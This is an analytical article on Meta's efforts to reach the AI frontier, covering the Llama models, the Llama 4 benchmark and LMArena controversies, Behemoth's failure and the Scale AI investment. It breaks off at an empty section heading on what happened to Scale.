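# Meta's return to the AI frontier: from Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

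## What being at the frontier means, and where Meta stood before 2025

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released two large AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that the company had reached the "frontier" with them (Forlini, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), called them "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world" in an interview with Fried (*Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

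Both statements need testing, because most of the evidence on launch day came from Meta, including the benchmark results it published. Fried said independent testing was the thing to watch. Meta's recent history is another reason for caution. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports allegations by critics that benchmark answers had got into the training data of Llama 4, Meta's flagship model of April 2025.

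Meta's main rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Zuckerberg has run Meta since it began as Facebook in 2004. Wang co-founded Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and was 28 when Zuckerberg put him in charge of Meta's AI work in 2025. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes the appointment as a bet on an outsider over a veteran researcher.

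### How a developer makes a model

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the network and adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, gives unusually full figures for this stage. Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. This took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost 50 times as many as for the largest Llama 2 model.

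A base model has learned about language and the world, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant. For Llama 3, the team repeated a cycle of three techniques: sampling several answers to a prompt and keeping the best, training the model to imitate good answers, and training it on pairs of answers so that the one people preferred became more likely. The team avoided more complex kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, because these tend to be less stable and harder to scale. Meta later changed course, and *Muse Wonder* (2026), the launch post for the new models, credits scaling in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

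Much current post-training aims to produce agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a mailbox. In *Muse Wonder*, an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg said that Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents", and that this requires a particular mix of skills, with image and video understanding among the most important. Developers who train for different uses will tend to do best on different tests.

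A model's performance depends on both its training and how much computation it uses on a task before answering. Many models have a setting for this, called reasoning effort, and "max" is usually the highest level. One model can therefore have several scores on the same test, and a score is hard to interpret without its effort setting.

### How testers measure it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. MMLU, for years the standard test of general knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions in the humanities, sciences and social sciences. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions that pass a set of checks. Small differences in scores on such tests may be due to chance. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports HumanEval scores of 89.0 for Llama 3 405B and 92.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model, with margins of error of 4.8 and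 4.2 points.

The software around the model during a test, called the harness, supplies its prompts, tools and limits, and can change its score. Even on multiple-choice questions, the form of the prompt can matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Llama 3 405B on MMLU by 89.9 to 87.3 when the Llama team put five worked examples before each question, but Llama 3 405B led by 88.6 to 88.3 when the team gave no examples and had the models reason step by step. The team also varied the answer labels, the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt, and found its largest base model very robust to all of these changes. An agent's harness controls far more, including which tools the model has and how long it can work, so scores can differ more.

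*Life After Llama* reports a larger gap for Muse Spark, MSL's first model, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% in the model's "thinking" mode, while Meta reported 58% in "contemplating" mode, which runs several agents in parallel and combines their answers. Both numbers may be accurate, but the tester and the mode both differed, so the results don't show how much of the 18-point difference came from the mode.

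Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. It can happen by accident, since benchmarks circulate on the web and pretraining draws on the web. The Llama team looked for it by searching for runs of eight tokens that occurred both in a test question and in the pretraining data, then comparing scores on the clean questions with scores on the whole test. The results varied widely:

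- On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the method flagged 85% of the questions and put the 405B model's resulting gain at 14.3 points.
- On Natural Questions it flagged 52%, with an estimated gain of only 0.8 points.
- On MMLU and HumanEval it flagged so many questions that the team could not make a usable estimate at all.

This last result is awkward, because MMLU and HumanEval were among the tests that developers quoted most at the time.

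Keeping a benchmark's questions private offers some protection against contamination. *How far behind are open models?* compares models that anyone can download with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. The downloadable models trailed by roughly four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. Contamination would produce that pattern, as would training aimed at well-known tests, known as "benchmaxxing".

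A composite index combines several benchmarks into a single score. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combined ten when Muse Spark came out, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, also combines many. An index reduces the effect of any one test's quirks, but it cannot correct for a flaw the tests share, and a developer's rank depends partly on which tests the index's makers chose.

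### Three meanings of "at the frontier"

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose measured abilities are at or near the best available when its developer releases it. Saying that a model meets this definition can mean at least three different things.

The strictest definition of being at the frontier requires a model to come first on an overall measure, such as a composite index. Barring ties, only one model can do so at a time, and it rarely stays first for long. Anthropic released its next top model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026, four weeks after Muse Wonder.

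People more often use "at the frontier" to mean that a model is close to the leader, which can be tested only if they say how close. Between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 index points, or four months, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI describes those models as lagging the frontier, so at least in its usage, a model four months behind is not at the frontier. The distance also depends on the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

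A developer can also claim to be first on some kinds of task. This is the easiest claim to support, because there are hundreds of benchmarks and the developer chooses which results to publish. Such a lead can still matter a good deal to customers, since a company that wants software to handle its contracts has little reason to care which model is best at physics. The claim's credibility depends on whether the tests represent the kind of work named and whether anyone other than the developer gets the same result.

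Wang told Fried that the models are "competitive with the best" in general and "particularly state of the art" on personal and professional agent work. He did not claim first place overall, so it would be unfair to judge Meta by that standard.

All three claims compare released models only. The leading developers hold stronger models back, sometimes for months, while they test them or use them in their own research. A model can also be partly released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A company that matches its rivals' products may therefore still be behind their unreleased models, and outsiders have no good way to measure the gap.

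### The Llama models, 2023 to 2024

The word "return" implies that Meta had been at the frontier before. The case for that rests on Llama, the series of language models the company began in February 2023.

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) presented four models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, which Meta released to researchers. Its main idea was that a smaller model trained for longer takes more compute to train than a larger one of equal ability, but less to run. In the paper's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks, and the largest version was competitive with Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. The largest version trailed both on MMLU, and Touvron and colleagues thought this might be because it had been trained on far fewer books and academic papers. The models used for comparison were also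 somewhat old, as GPT-3 dated from 2020 and the other two from 2022.

Llama 2 followed in July 2023, with a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. The paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presented chat models alongside the base models. The research firm SemiAnalysis later called the 70-billion-parameter version the first open model to approach the frontier, but it compared the model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI had already released GPT-4.

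Meta made its strongest claim to being at the frontier on 23 July 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B. *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model" and said it rivalled the best closed models. The table gives selected scores from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. For other developers' models, Meta ran the tests itself where it could and reported either its own result or the published figure, whichever was higher.

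| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder knowledge questions | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MATH | School and competition mathematics | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
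| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Nexus | Calling software tools | 58.7 | 50.3 | 56.1 | 45.7 |

Llama 3.1 405B beat that version of GPT-4 on 14 of the 16 results in Meta's full comparison. Among all the large models, it ranked first on five and tied for first on two. Meta also had people compare answers to about 7,000 prompts, which it kept from the teams building the model. They rated it about equal to GPT-4. Its results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were mixed, and it trailed Claude in coding and reasoning. The paper's summary was more modest than the announcement, describing the model as on a par with models such as GPT-4 and "close to matching the state-of-the-art".

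Some outside observers broadly agreed, including the independent developer Simon Willison, who wrote about the benchmark results at the time (Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*). He placed the model in the GPT-4 class and found it competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later measurements were less favorable. In November 2024, TIME reported on an Epoch AI study that found Meta had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, and that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also put the delay behind GPT-4 at more than a year, using a separate set of difficult coding tasks. By then, two Claude models had made significant advances over GPT-4.

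In mid-2024, Meta was near the frontier and ahead on a few benchmarks, but it did not lead overall. The standard tests of the day and later comparisons differ on how near it was. The later comparisons seem the better guide because they measured Meta's lag directly and did not come from Meta. The 2024 scores have no bearing on what counts as frontier performance now. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found HumanEval largely solved by May 2026, with Granite 4.1, a 30-billion-parameter model, matching Llama 3.1 405B.

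Meta's standing in 2024 owed at least as much to open weights. Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its parameters so that others can download, run and modify it. Meta and many others call this "open source". Developers could adapt Llama and run it on their own machines without sending data to Meta. By July 2024 they had downloaded Llama models more than 300 million times, by Meta's count. Zuckerberg argued that openness would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few hands. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported skeptics' view that Meta had come late and hoped to disrupt the field by giving away a powerful model.

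The policy meant Meta could lead in open-weight models while trailing the closed ones. It lost that lead in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3. The model set a new high for open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, but a closed model had reached the same level almost ten months earlier.

Meta's commitment to open source then weakened. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, 2025), and Muse Spark came out in 2026 as a closed model. At the launch of Muse Wonder, Meta would not say whether it would open-source any model in that family. Wang told Fried that the company was "still committed to open source" and pointed to Muse Glimmer, another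 model, whose weights Meta had recently released.

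## April to June 2025: what went wrong with Llama 4

Meta released its next models on Saturday, 5 April 2025, when DeepSeek had led the open-weight field for a little over three months. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two models that anyone could download, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts | Advertised context length |
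|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16 | 10 million tokens |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128 | 1 million tokens |
| Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 16 | not given |

In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison (2025) noted Maverick's context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design new to Meta, called mixture of experts. A dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits some of its layers into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. Maverick alternates dense layers with mixture-of-experts layers. Each mixture-of-experts layer has one shared expert and 128 routed experts, and every token goes to the shared expert and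 one routed expert, leaving the other 127 unused for that token.

Maverick therefore uses about 4% of its parameters for each token, and does roughly a twenty-fourth as much arithmetic as Llama 3.1 405B. The design doesn't save memory, because the next token may need a different expert, so all of them have to be loaded. Maverick needs a whole server of Nvidia's H100 chips, while a compressed version of Scout fits on a single chip.

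Meta also used Behemoth to train the smaller models through distillation, in which a small model learns to match a large model's predictions as well as to predict the text itself. Meta did this during Maverick's pretraining and credited it with large gains in quality.

Meta also changed its approach to post-training. The Llama 3 team had avoided complex reinforcement learning, but Meta relied on it heavily for Llama 4, after discarding as too easy more than half of the examples the models were meant to imitate (95% for Behemoth). The Llama 4 models still didn't reason step by step before answering. Meta's first model to do so was Muse Spark, a year later, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all had such models by the time Llama 4 came out.

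### How good the released models were

Meta said that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash across a broad range of tests and matched the new DeepSeek V3 in reasoning and coding. Independent measurements partly supported this. Just after the launch, Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points on its composite index, against 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek V3, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Within days, Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", which raised Maverick's score to 50 and Scout's from 36 to 43. Scout's seven-point gain was larger than the original four-point gap between Maverick and DeepSeek V3.

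Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page gives the model 132 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same as DeepSeek-V3 and four points above Llama 3.1. Maverick was weak at coding, scoring 16% on Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages. An OpenAI model released nine days later scored 32%.

At its release, Maverick ranked 15th of the 101 models that Epoch AI tracked. That was respectable for an open-weight model, but it did not make Maverick a frontier model by any usual definition. Maverick has since fallen to 160th of 248, level with Qwen3-8B, which has a fiftieth as many parameters.

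The advertised context lengths held up much less well. Meta had trained Scout on passages of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on its architecture to generalise to 10 million. As evidence, it offered tests of whether the model could find a planted piece of text in a long document, and a measure of how well it predicted code across 10 million tokens. The story site Fiction.live tested whether models could follow a plot, which is much harder than finding one passage. Its questions required them to track changes over time, make predictions, and distinguish what a character knows from what the reader knows. With 120,000 tokens of story, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Maverick did no better than Llama 3.3 70B, an older and smaller Meta model.

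Some of that gap may have had other causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, and Fiction.live ran the test within two days of the launch, when some hosting services may not have set up the Llama 4 models properly. Still, 120,000 tokens is less than half the length Meta had trained Scout on, and about 1% of the length it advertised. Meta was still advertising the 10-million-token window on its *Llama 4* product page in 2026.

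### The LMArena episode

An "experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena, the figure from the announcement that drew the most attention. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 and had become the best-known chatbot ranking. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie.

The site can't simply rank models by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for estimating skill from pairwise contests, as Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Each model gets a rating R, chosen so that the ratings fit the recorded votes as well as possible. On the chess-style scale that LMArena uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

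P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%. Ratings near the top are close together, so a model that becomes slightly less popular with voters can lose many places. The method also assumes that the contests are a fair sample, an assumption that became important later.

The experimental Maverick entered the LMArena ranking in second place, with a score of 1417. Users were puzzled, because the model they had downloaded didn't seem that good. Researchers then found a note in Meta's materials that the version on LMArena was "optimized for conversationality". TechCrunch reported this first, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Meta had used the word "experimental" in its announcement, but most readers would have taken 1417 as the score of the model they could download.

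LMArena responded two days after the release with a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, saying that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking and tighten its rules, and it published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In these, the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The model fell from second place to fifth under an LMArena setting that tries to correct for length and formatting.

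The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd when the site tested it. By late April it was 35th, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Zuckerberg in an interview. The drop may have been less serious in practice than it looks. The Decoder noted that many of the models' scores differed only marginally, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A good model could therefore rank low on this leaderboard. Comparing the two Mavericks is more informative, because the site ran the same test within days on two versions that Meta had presented under nearly the same name.

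It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. Despite its headline, heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* observed that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But Meta did not say that the score did not apply to the model people could download. Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel, in remarks that Willison quoted, that it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a Maverick that could be "way at the top". He said the released version had no such tuning, and that Meta would be guided mainly by how people used its products because he thought many benchmarks were easy to game. That approach is sensible, but it doesn't explain why Meta put the tuned version's score at the top of its announcement.

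### Private testing before the launch

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published at the end of the same month, made the episode look like part of a wider practice. Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025 to find models that developers were testing there under false names. They counted 27 from Meta in March, just before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google over the three months. Including LMArena's separate ranking for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43.

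The objection to this is statistical. A measured rating is partly skill and partly luck in who votes on what. If a developer submits N variants and publishes only the best result, it is choosing partly for luck, and the expected value of the highest rating is greater than the expected value of any typical one:

E[max(R₁, …, R_N)] > E[R_k], for N of at least 2.

The size of the gain depends on how widely the ratings vary, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In one place, its simulation shows a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. For normally distributed ratings, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87. The first figure therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The simulation establishes the direction of the bias, but the size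 it gives depends largely on the assumed spread of ratings.

Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real LMArena site. Most of the lead researchers work at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site, as the paper discloses. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of around 20 points or more, so chance alone would produce a gap like the one between the identical copies. The test was partly meant to show that a developer allowed to pick the higher rating benefits from chance.

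Private testing also gives developers more data. A developer that serves its own models to the site sees every prompt visitors send them, so testing more variants brings in more prompts. The researchers trained a model on mixtures with different shares of LMArena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test meant to resemble the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

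LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this:

- Its own analysis put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.
- It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere itself test nine.
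- It objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so a gain there says little about votes from people.

The reply did not dispute the count of 27. *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept the number in its abstract for the NeurIPS conference, but now attributed it to "one provider" without naming Meta.

Much of the disagreement over the size of the bias comes from counting different things. LMArena counted only luck as bias, so if a developer tried many variants and found one that people truly preferred, it thought the leaderboard was working properly. Singh and colleagues were worried about that case too, because variants of similar overall quality can differ in how well they suit LMArena's voters, and a developer that picks by votes will tend to choose the ones that suit them. Willison thought LMArena's first reply on X had missed the main point, which was that companies have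 a strong incentive to game the ranking if they can submit dozens of models and publish only the best score, and that the public never sees the other scores.

The Llama 4 case supports the critics more than the 11-point estimate suggests. LMArena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but the experimental Maverick was not publicly available. Luck in the votes cannot plausibly explain the gap between second place and 32nd, so people must have liked the experimental version substantially more than the released one. It is still unknown how Meta used its 27 variants. Singh and colleagues had no access to the variants' final scores and could not show that the experimental Maverick was the best of them.

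LMArena changed its practice somewhat. It planned to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would also mark the developer's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The paper's recommendations went much further, and included publishing every score and limiting developers to perhaps three variants at a time.

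### The accusation about test data

The same weekend, an anonymous writer who claimed to have worked on Llama 4 and resigned over it made a more serious charge. The writer alleged that the model kept falling short of the best open models in internal tests, and that the company's leadership then suggested mixing benchmark test sets into post-training to make the results look acceptable. According to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the writer also said they had asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report and had heard that a vice-president had resigned for the same reason.

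The claim that Meta had trained on test sets, if true, would have meant deliberate contamination. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied it within days, as ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported. He wrote that it was "simply not true" and that Meta would never do that. He blamed the uneven quality users had noticed on outside services, which he said would need several days to get their versions of the models working properly.

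The accusation is unproven. The post came with no documents, and by its own account its remark about the vice-president was secondhand. The denial is not strong evidence either, since it came from the executive responsible for the models. Meta could have supported it with a contamination analysis like the Llama 3 team's, but the launch announcement didn't include one. The independent scores don't settle the matter, because Artificial Analysis ran well-known tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and a model trained on the answers would do well on them whoever ran them. Maverick's poor results on Fiction.live's stories are consistent with the accusation but could equally reflect an ordinary weakness with long texts.

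In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found a start-up, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores (Heikkilä, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*). Zuckerberg had acknowledged only one customised version on one leaderboard. LeCun was senior enough to know, but a separate unit had built Llama 4, and he was leaving after disagreements over the company's direction. He did not name the other benchmarks. He also did not say that anyone had trained on test questions, so his remarks do not confirm the anonymous post, although readers have often conflated the two.

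### Behemoth

Meta had hoped to release Behemoth in April 2025, in time for its first AI conference for developers, and then moved its internal target to June. In mid-May, the Wall Street Journal report *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (Dow Jones, 2025) said the target had slipped again, to autumn or later. People familiar with the matter said engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly and staff doubted it was enough of an advance to justify a release. Meta's spokesman declined to comment. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) noted that the company had never publicly committed to a date.

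In its April announcement, Meta claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, and called it one of the smartest language models in the world. Six weeks later, some of Meta's engineers and researchers were concerned that the model would not live up to those claims. Meta eventually gave up on it. Lockwood's *Llama 4* attributes the decision to poor performance.

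Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) gave the most detailed technical explanation in *Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis report published in July 2025. They present it as their own belief and do not cite Meta documents for it.

SemiAnalysis first blames the way Behemoth handled long texts. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to earlier ones. In standard attention, doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. To save memory, Behemoth used chunked attention, which cuts the text into fixed blocks and lets a token draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. The first token of each block therefore starts with no context. Some layers still covered the whole text, but SemiAnalysis thinks there were too few. This would hurt reasoning in particular, because a long chain of reasoning runs across several blocks. SemiAnalysis adds that Meta lacked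 the long-context tests that would have revealed the problem early.

Another suspected cause was the routing between experts. Most mixture-of-experts models use token choice, in which the router picks the best experts for each token. Some experts may then get too much of the work and others too little. Behemoth began with expert choice, in which the router picks the best tokens for each expert. If a batch has T tokens, the model has E experts and each token should go to K experts on average, then each expert receives

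N = K × T / E

tokens. With 128,000 tokens, 16 experts and K = 1, that is 8,000 each. All the experts stay equally busy, which makes training on large clusters more efficient. When the finished model is in use, however, it writes one token at a time, and the router has hardly any tokens to choose from. Meta switched to token choice partway through training. Switching is normal for this kind of model, but SemiAnalysis judged that it left Behemoth clearly worse than if Meta had used token choice from the start.

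Meta also switched midway from public collections of web pages to pages gathered by its own crawler, and the team had trouble cleaning the new data and removing duplicates at that scale. Patel and colleagues saw Meta's investment in Scale AI as a direct response to these problems.

Their last explanation is that research groups pursued competing directions and nobody in management had the authority or the judgment to choose between them. They also say some design choices went into the model without ablations, small experiments that add or remove one feature to see whether it helps. Meta's announcement had described a much more orderly process, including a new method for reliably setting a large model's training parameters from smaller runs.

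LeCun said that Zuckerberg had pressed the generative AI unit to move faster, that communication broke down, and that the unit then stuck to ideas that were "essentially safe and proved". SemiAnalysis, by contrast, describes a team that took too many untested risks. Both could be partly right, as a team in a hurry may ignore its own company's research and still skip the experiments it needs. LeCun also has a stake in the matter, since he believes language models are a dead end and wanted Meta to adopt ideas from his side of the company.

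SemiAnalysis's account has some indirect support. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it said it had rebuilt its model architecture, training methods and data selection, and that it would now test each generation before training a larger one. SemiAnalysis had criticized roughly the same areas. But a company starting again would probably have revised most of them anyway, so the match is weak evidence at best.

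Senior Meta executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress on Behemoth, and by mid-May they were considering major management changes. Eleven of the 14 researchers on the original LLaMA paper had already left the company, though a different team had built the later models. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Other developers were also running late that spring, including OpenAI with GPT-5 and Anthropic with a larger Claude model. Meta's case was worse because it had already published scores for Behemoth, which it couldn't finish.

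### What it did to trust in Meta's figures

A year later, journalists still read Meta's benchmark results with Llama 4 in mind. In April 2026, Kahn wrote that Muse Spark seemed to put Meta back in the race if its scores held up under independent testing, and reminded readers that Meta had been caught manipulating results before. Kahn's account was harsher than the public record. It said Meta had admitted to several specialised versions of Llama 4, each tuned to raise scores in a particular area, which is closer to LeCun's description than to anything Zuckerberg conceded. *Life After Llama*, from the same month, mentioned only the contamination allegation, which has the least evidence behind it.

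These two explanations call for different checks. If Meta's fault was publishing the score of a version nobody could use, outsiders can correct for it by testing the released model, as LMArena did within a week. If Meta had trained on the answers, repeating the same public tests would produce the same inflated scores, and outsiders would need to test the model on questions Meta had never seen.

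## June to August 2025: the Scale AI investment and the hiring of researchers

On 12 June 2025, ten weeks after releasing Llama 4, Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, left to lead Meta's AI work. By the end of the month Zuckerberg had also hired 11 researchers and engineers from other companies and put Meta's AI teams into one new division.

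### What Scale AI did

Scale, founded in 2016, sold AI developers the human labour needed to produce training data. At first its contractors mostly labelled images and text for customers such as self-driving car companies. Language models then created demand for people to write and compare answers for post-training. As the models improved, this work required better-qualified people, so Scale recruited contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees. A single annotation could cost as much as $100, according to *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Ada Derana. Scale's revenue in 2024 was $870 million, most of it from companies building generative AI.

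Scale also tested models. It created Humanity's Last Exam with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Meta already owned almost half of Scale when it later tested Muse Spark on the exam.

Customers often had to show Scale proprietary data and unreleased products so that its contractors could work on them. Scale therefore knew a good deal about what several competing developers were trying to teach their models.

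### The terms of the deal

The price implies a value for the whole company of

$14.3 billion / 0.49 = $29.2 billion,

or $29.3 billion using the slightly higher figure of $14.35 billion from Wilson Sonsini (2025), Scale's law firm. That was about 33 times Scale's revenue for 2024. It was also about double the valuation of nearly $14 billion that Scale AI had announced in May 2024, after a funding round in which Meta itself took part.

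Scale distributed the proceeds of Meta's investment to its shareholders and to staff with vested equity, who also kept their remaining share of the company. The deal therefore worked much like a purchase of shares from the existing owners and, unlike an ordinary funding round, gave Scale little new money to spend on growth. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) put Wang's own cash and equity in the deal at more than $5 billion. This was the value of a co-founder's stake in Scale, not pay like the packages described below.

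Meta received no voting power in Scale, according to a Scale spokesperson cited in OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reported, citing one person familiar with the terms, that the voting rights attached to Meta's stake would go to Wang, who had not had voting control of Scale before. If that is right, the person running Meta's AI division also gained control of its supplier. Wang stayed on Scale's board and was its chairman by July 2026.

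Taking a stake of just under half, with no votes, may also have helped Meta with regulators. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* notes that the US Federal Trade Commission was already challenging Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Other large companies had recently made similar deals. Microsoft had hired the chief executive of the chatbot start-up Inflection AI, and Google had hired key staff from Character.AI. In both cases, the investors got money and the start-up carried on without its leaders.

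### What Meta was paying for

Scale had about 1,500 employees, and Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that only a small number were expected to move to Meta.

Data is a more plausible motive. Meta said the two companies would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models", and SemiAnalysis saw the investment as a response to the data problems in Behemoth's training. But Meta was already a Scale customer and could have bought more data without buying any shares. The $14.3 billion it invested was about 95 times what Google, Scale's largest customer, spent on Scale's services in 2024 (about $150 million).

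The remaining explanation for the deal is that Meta wanted Wang. Scale's investors argued over whether the deal resembled Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which made an outside partner stronger, or its deal with Inflection, which took the leaders and left a weaker company behind. Scale told them it was like the OpenAI investment. One investor told Newcomer that the deal was in effect an exit and that there was no future for "Scale as Scale". The Information called it the most expensive "acquihire" ever, meaning the purchase of a company for its staff.

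If Scale had still been worth $14 billion, a 49% stake would have been worth about $6.9 billion, and Meta would have paid a premium of roughly $7.4 billion for everything else, including Wang. The true premium was probably smaller, because investors expected Scale's revenue to more than double in 2025, to $2 billion. Meta recorded $13.79 billion of the total as an investment in Scale's shares, but this accounting treatment is little evidence of why Meta wanted them.

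In a memo to staff at the end of June, Zuckerberg called Wang the most impressive founder of his generation and noted that Scale had been involved in developing almost all the leading models. Scale's involvement may have mattered as much as Wang's ability as a founder, because someone who had sold data to most of Meta's rivals would know what kinds they thought worth buying, even without passing on anything confidential.

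### What happened to Scale

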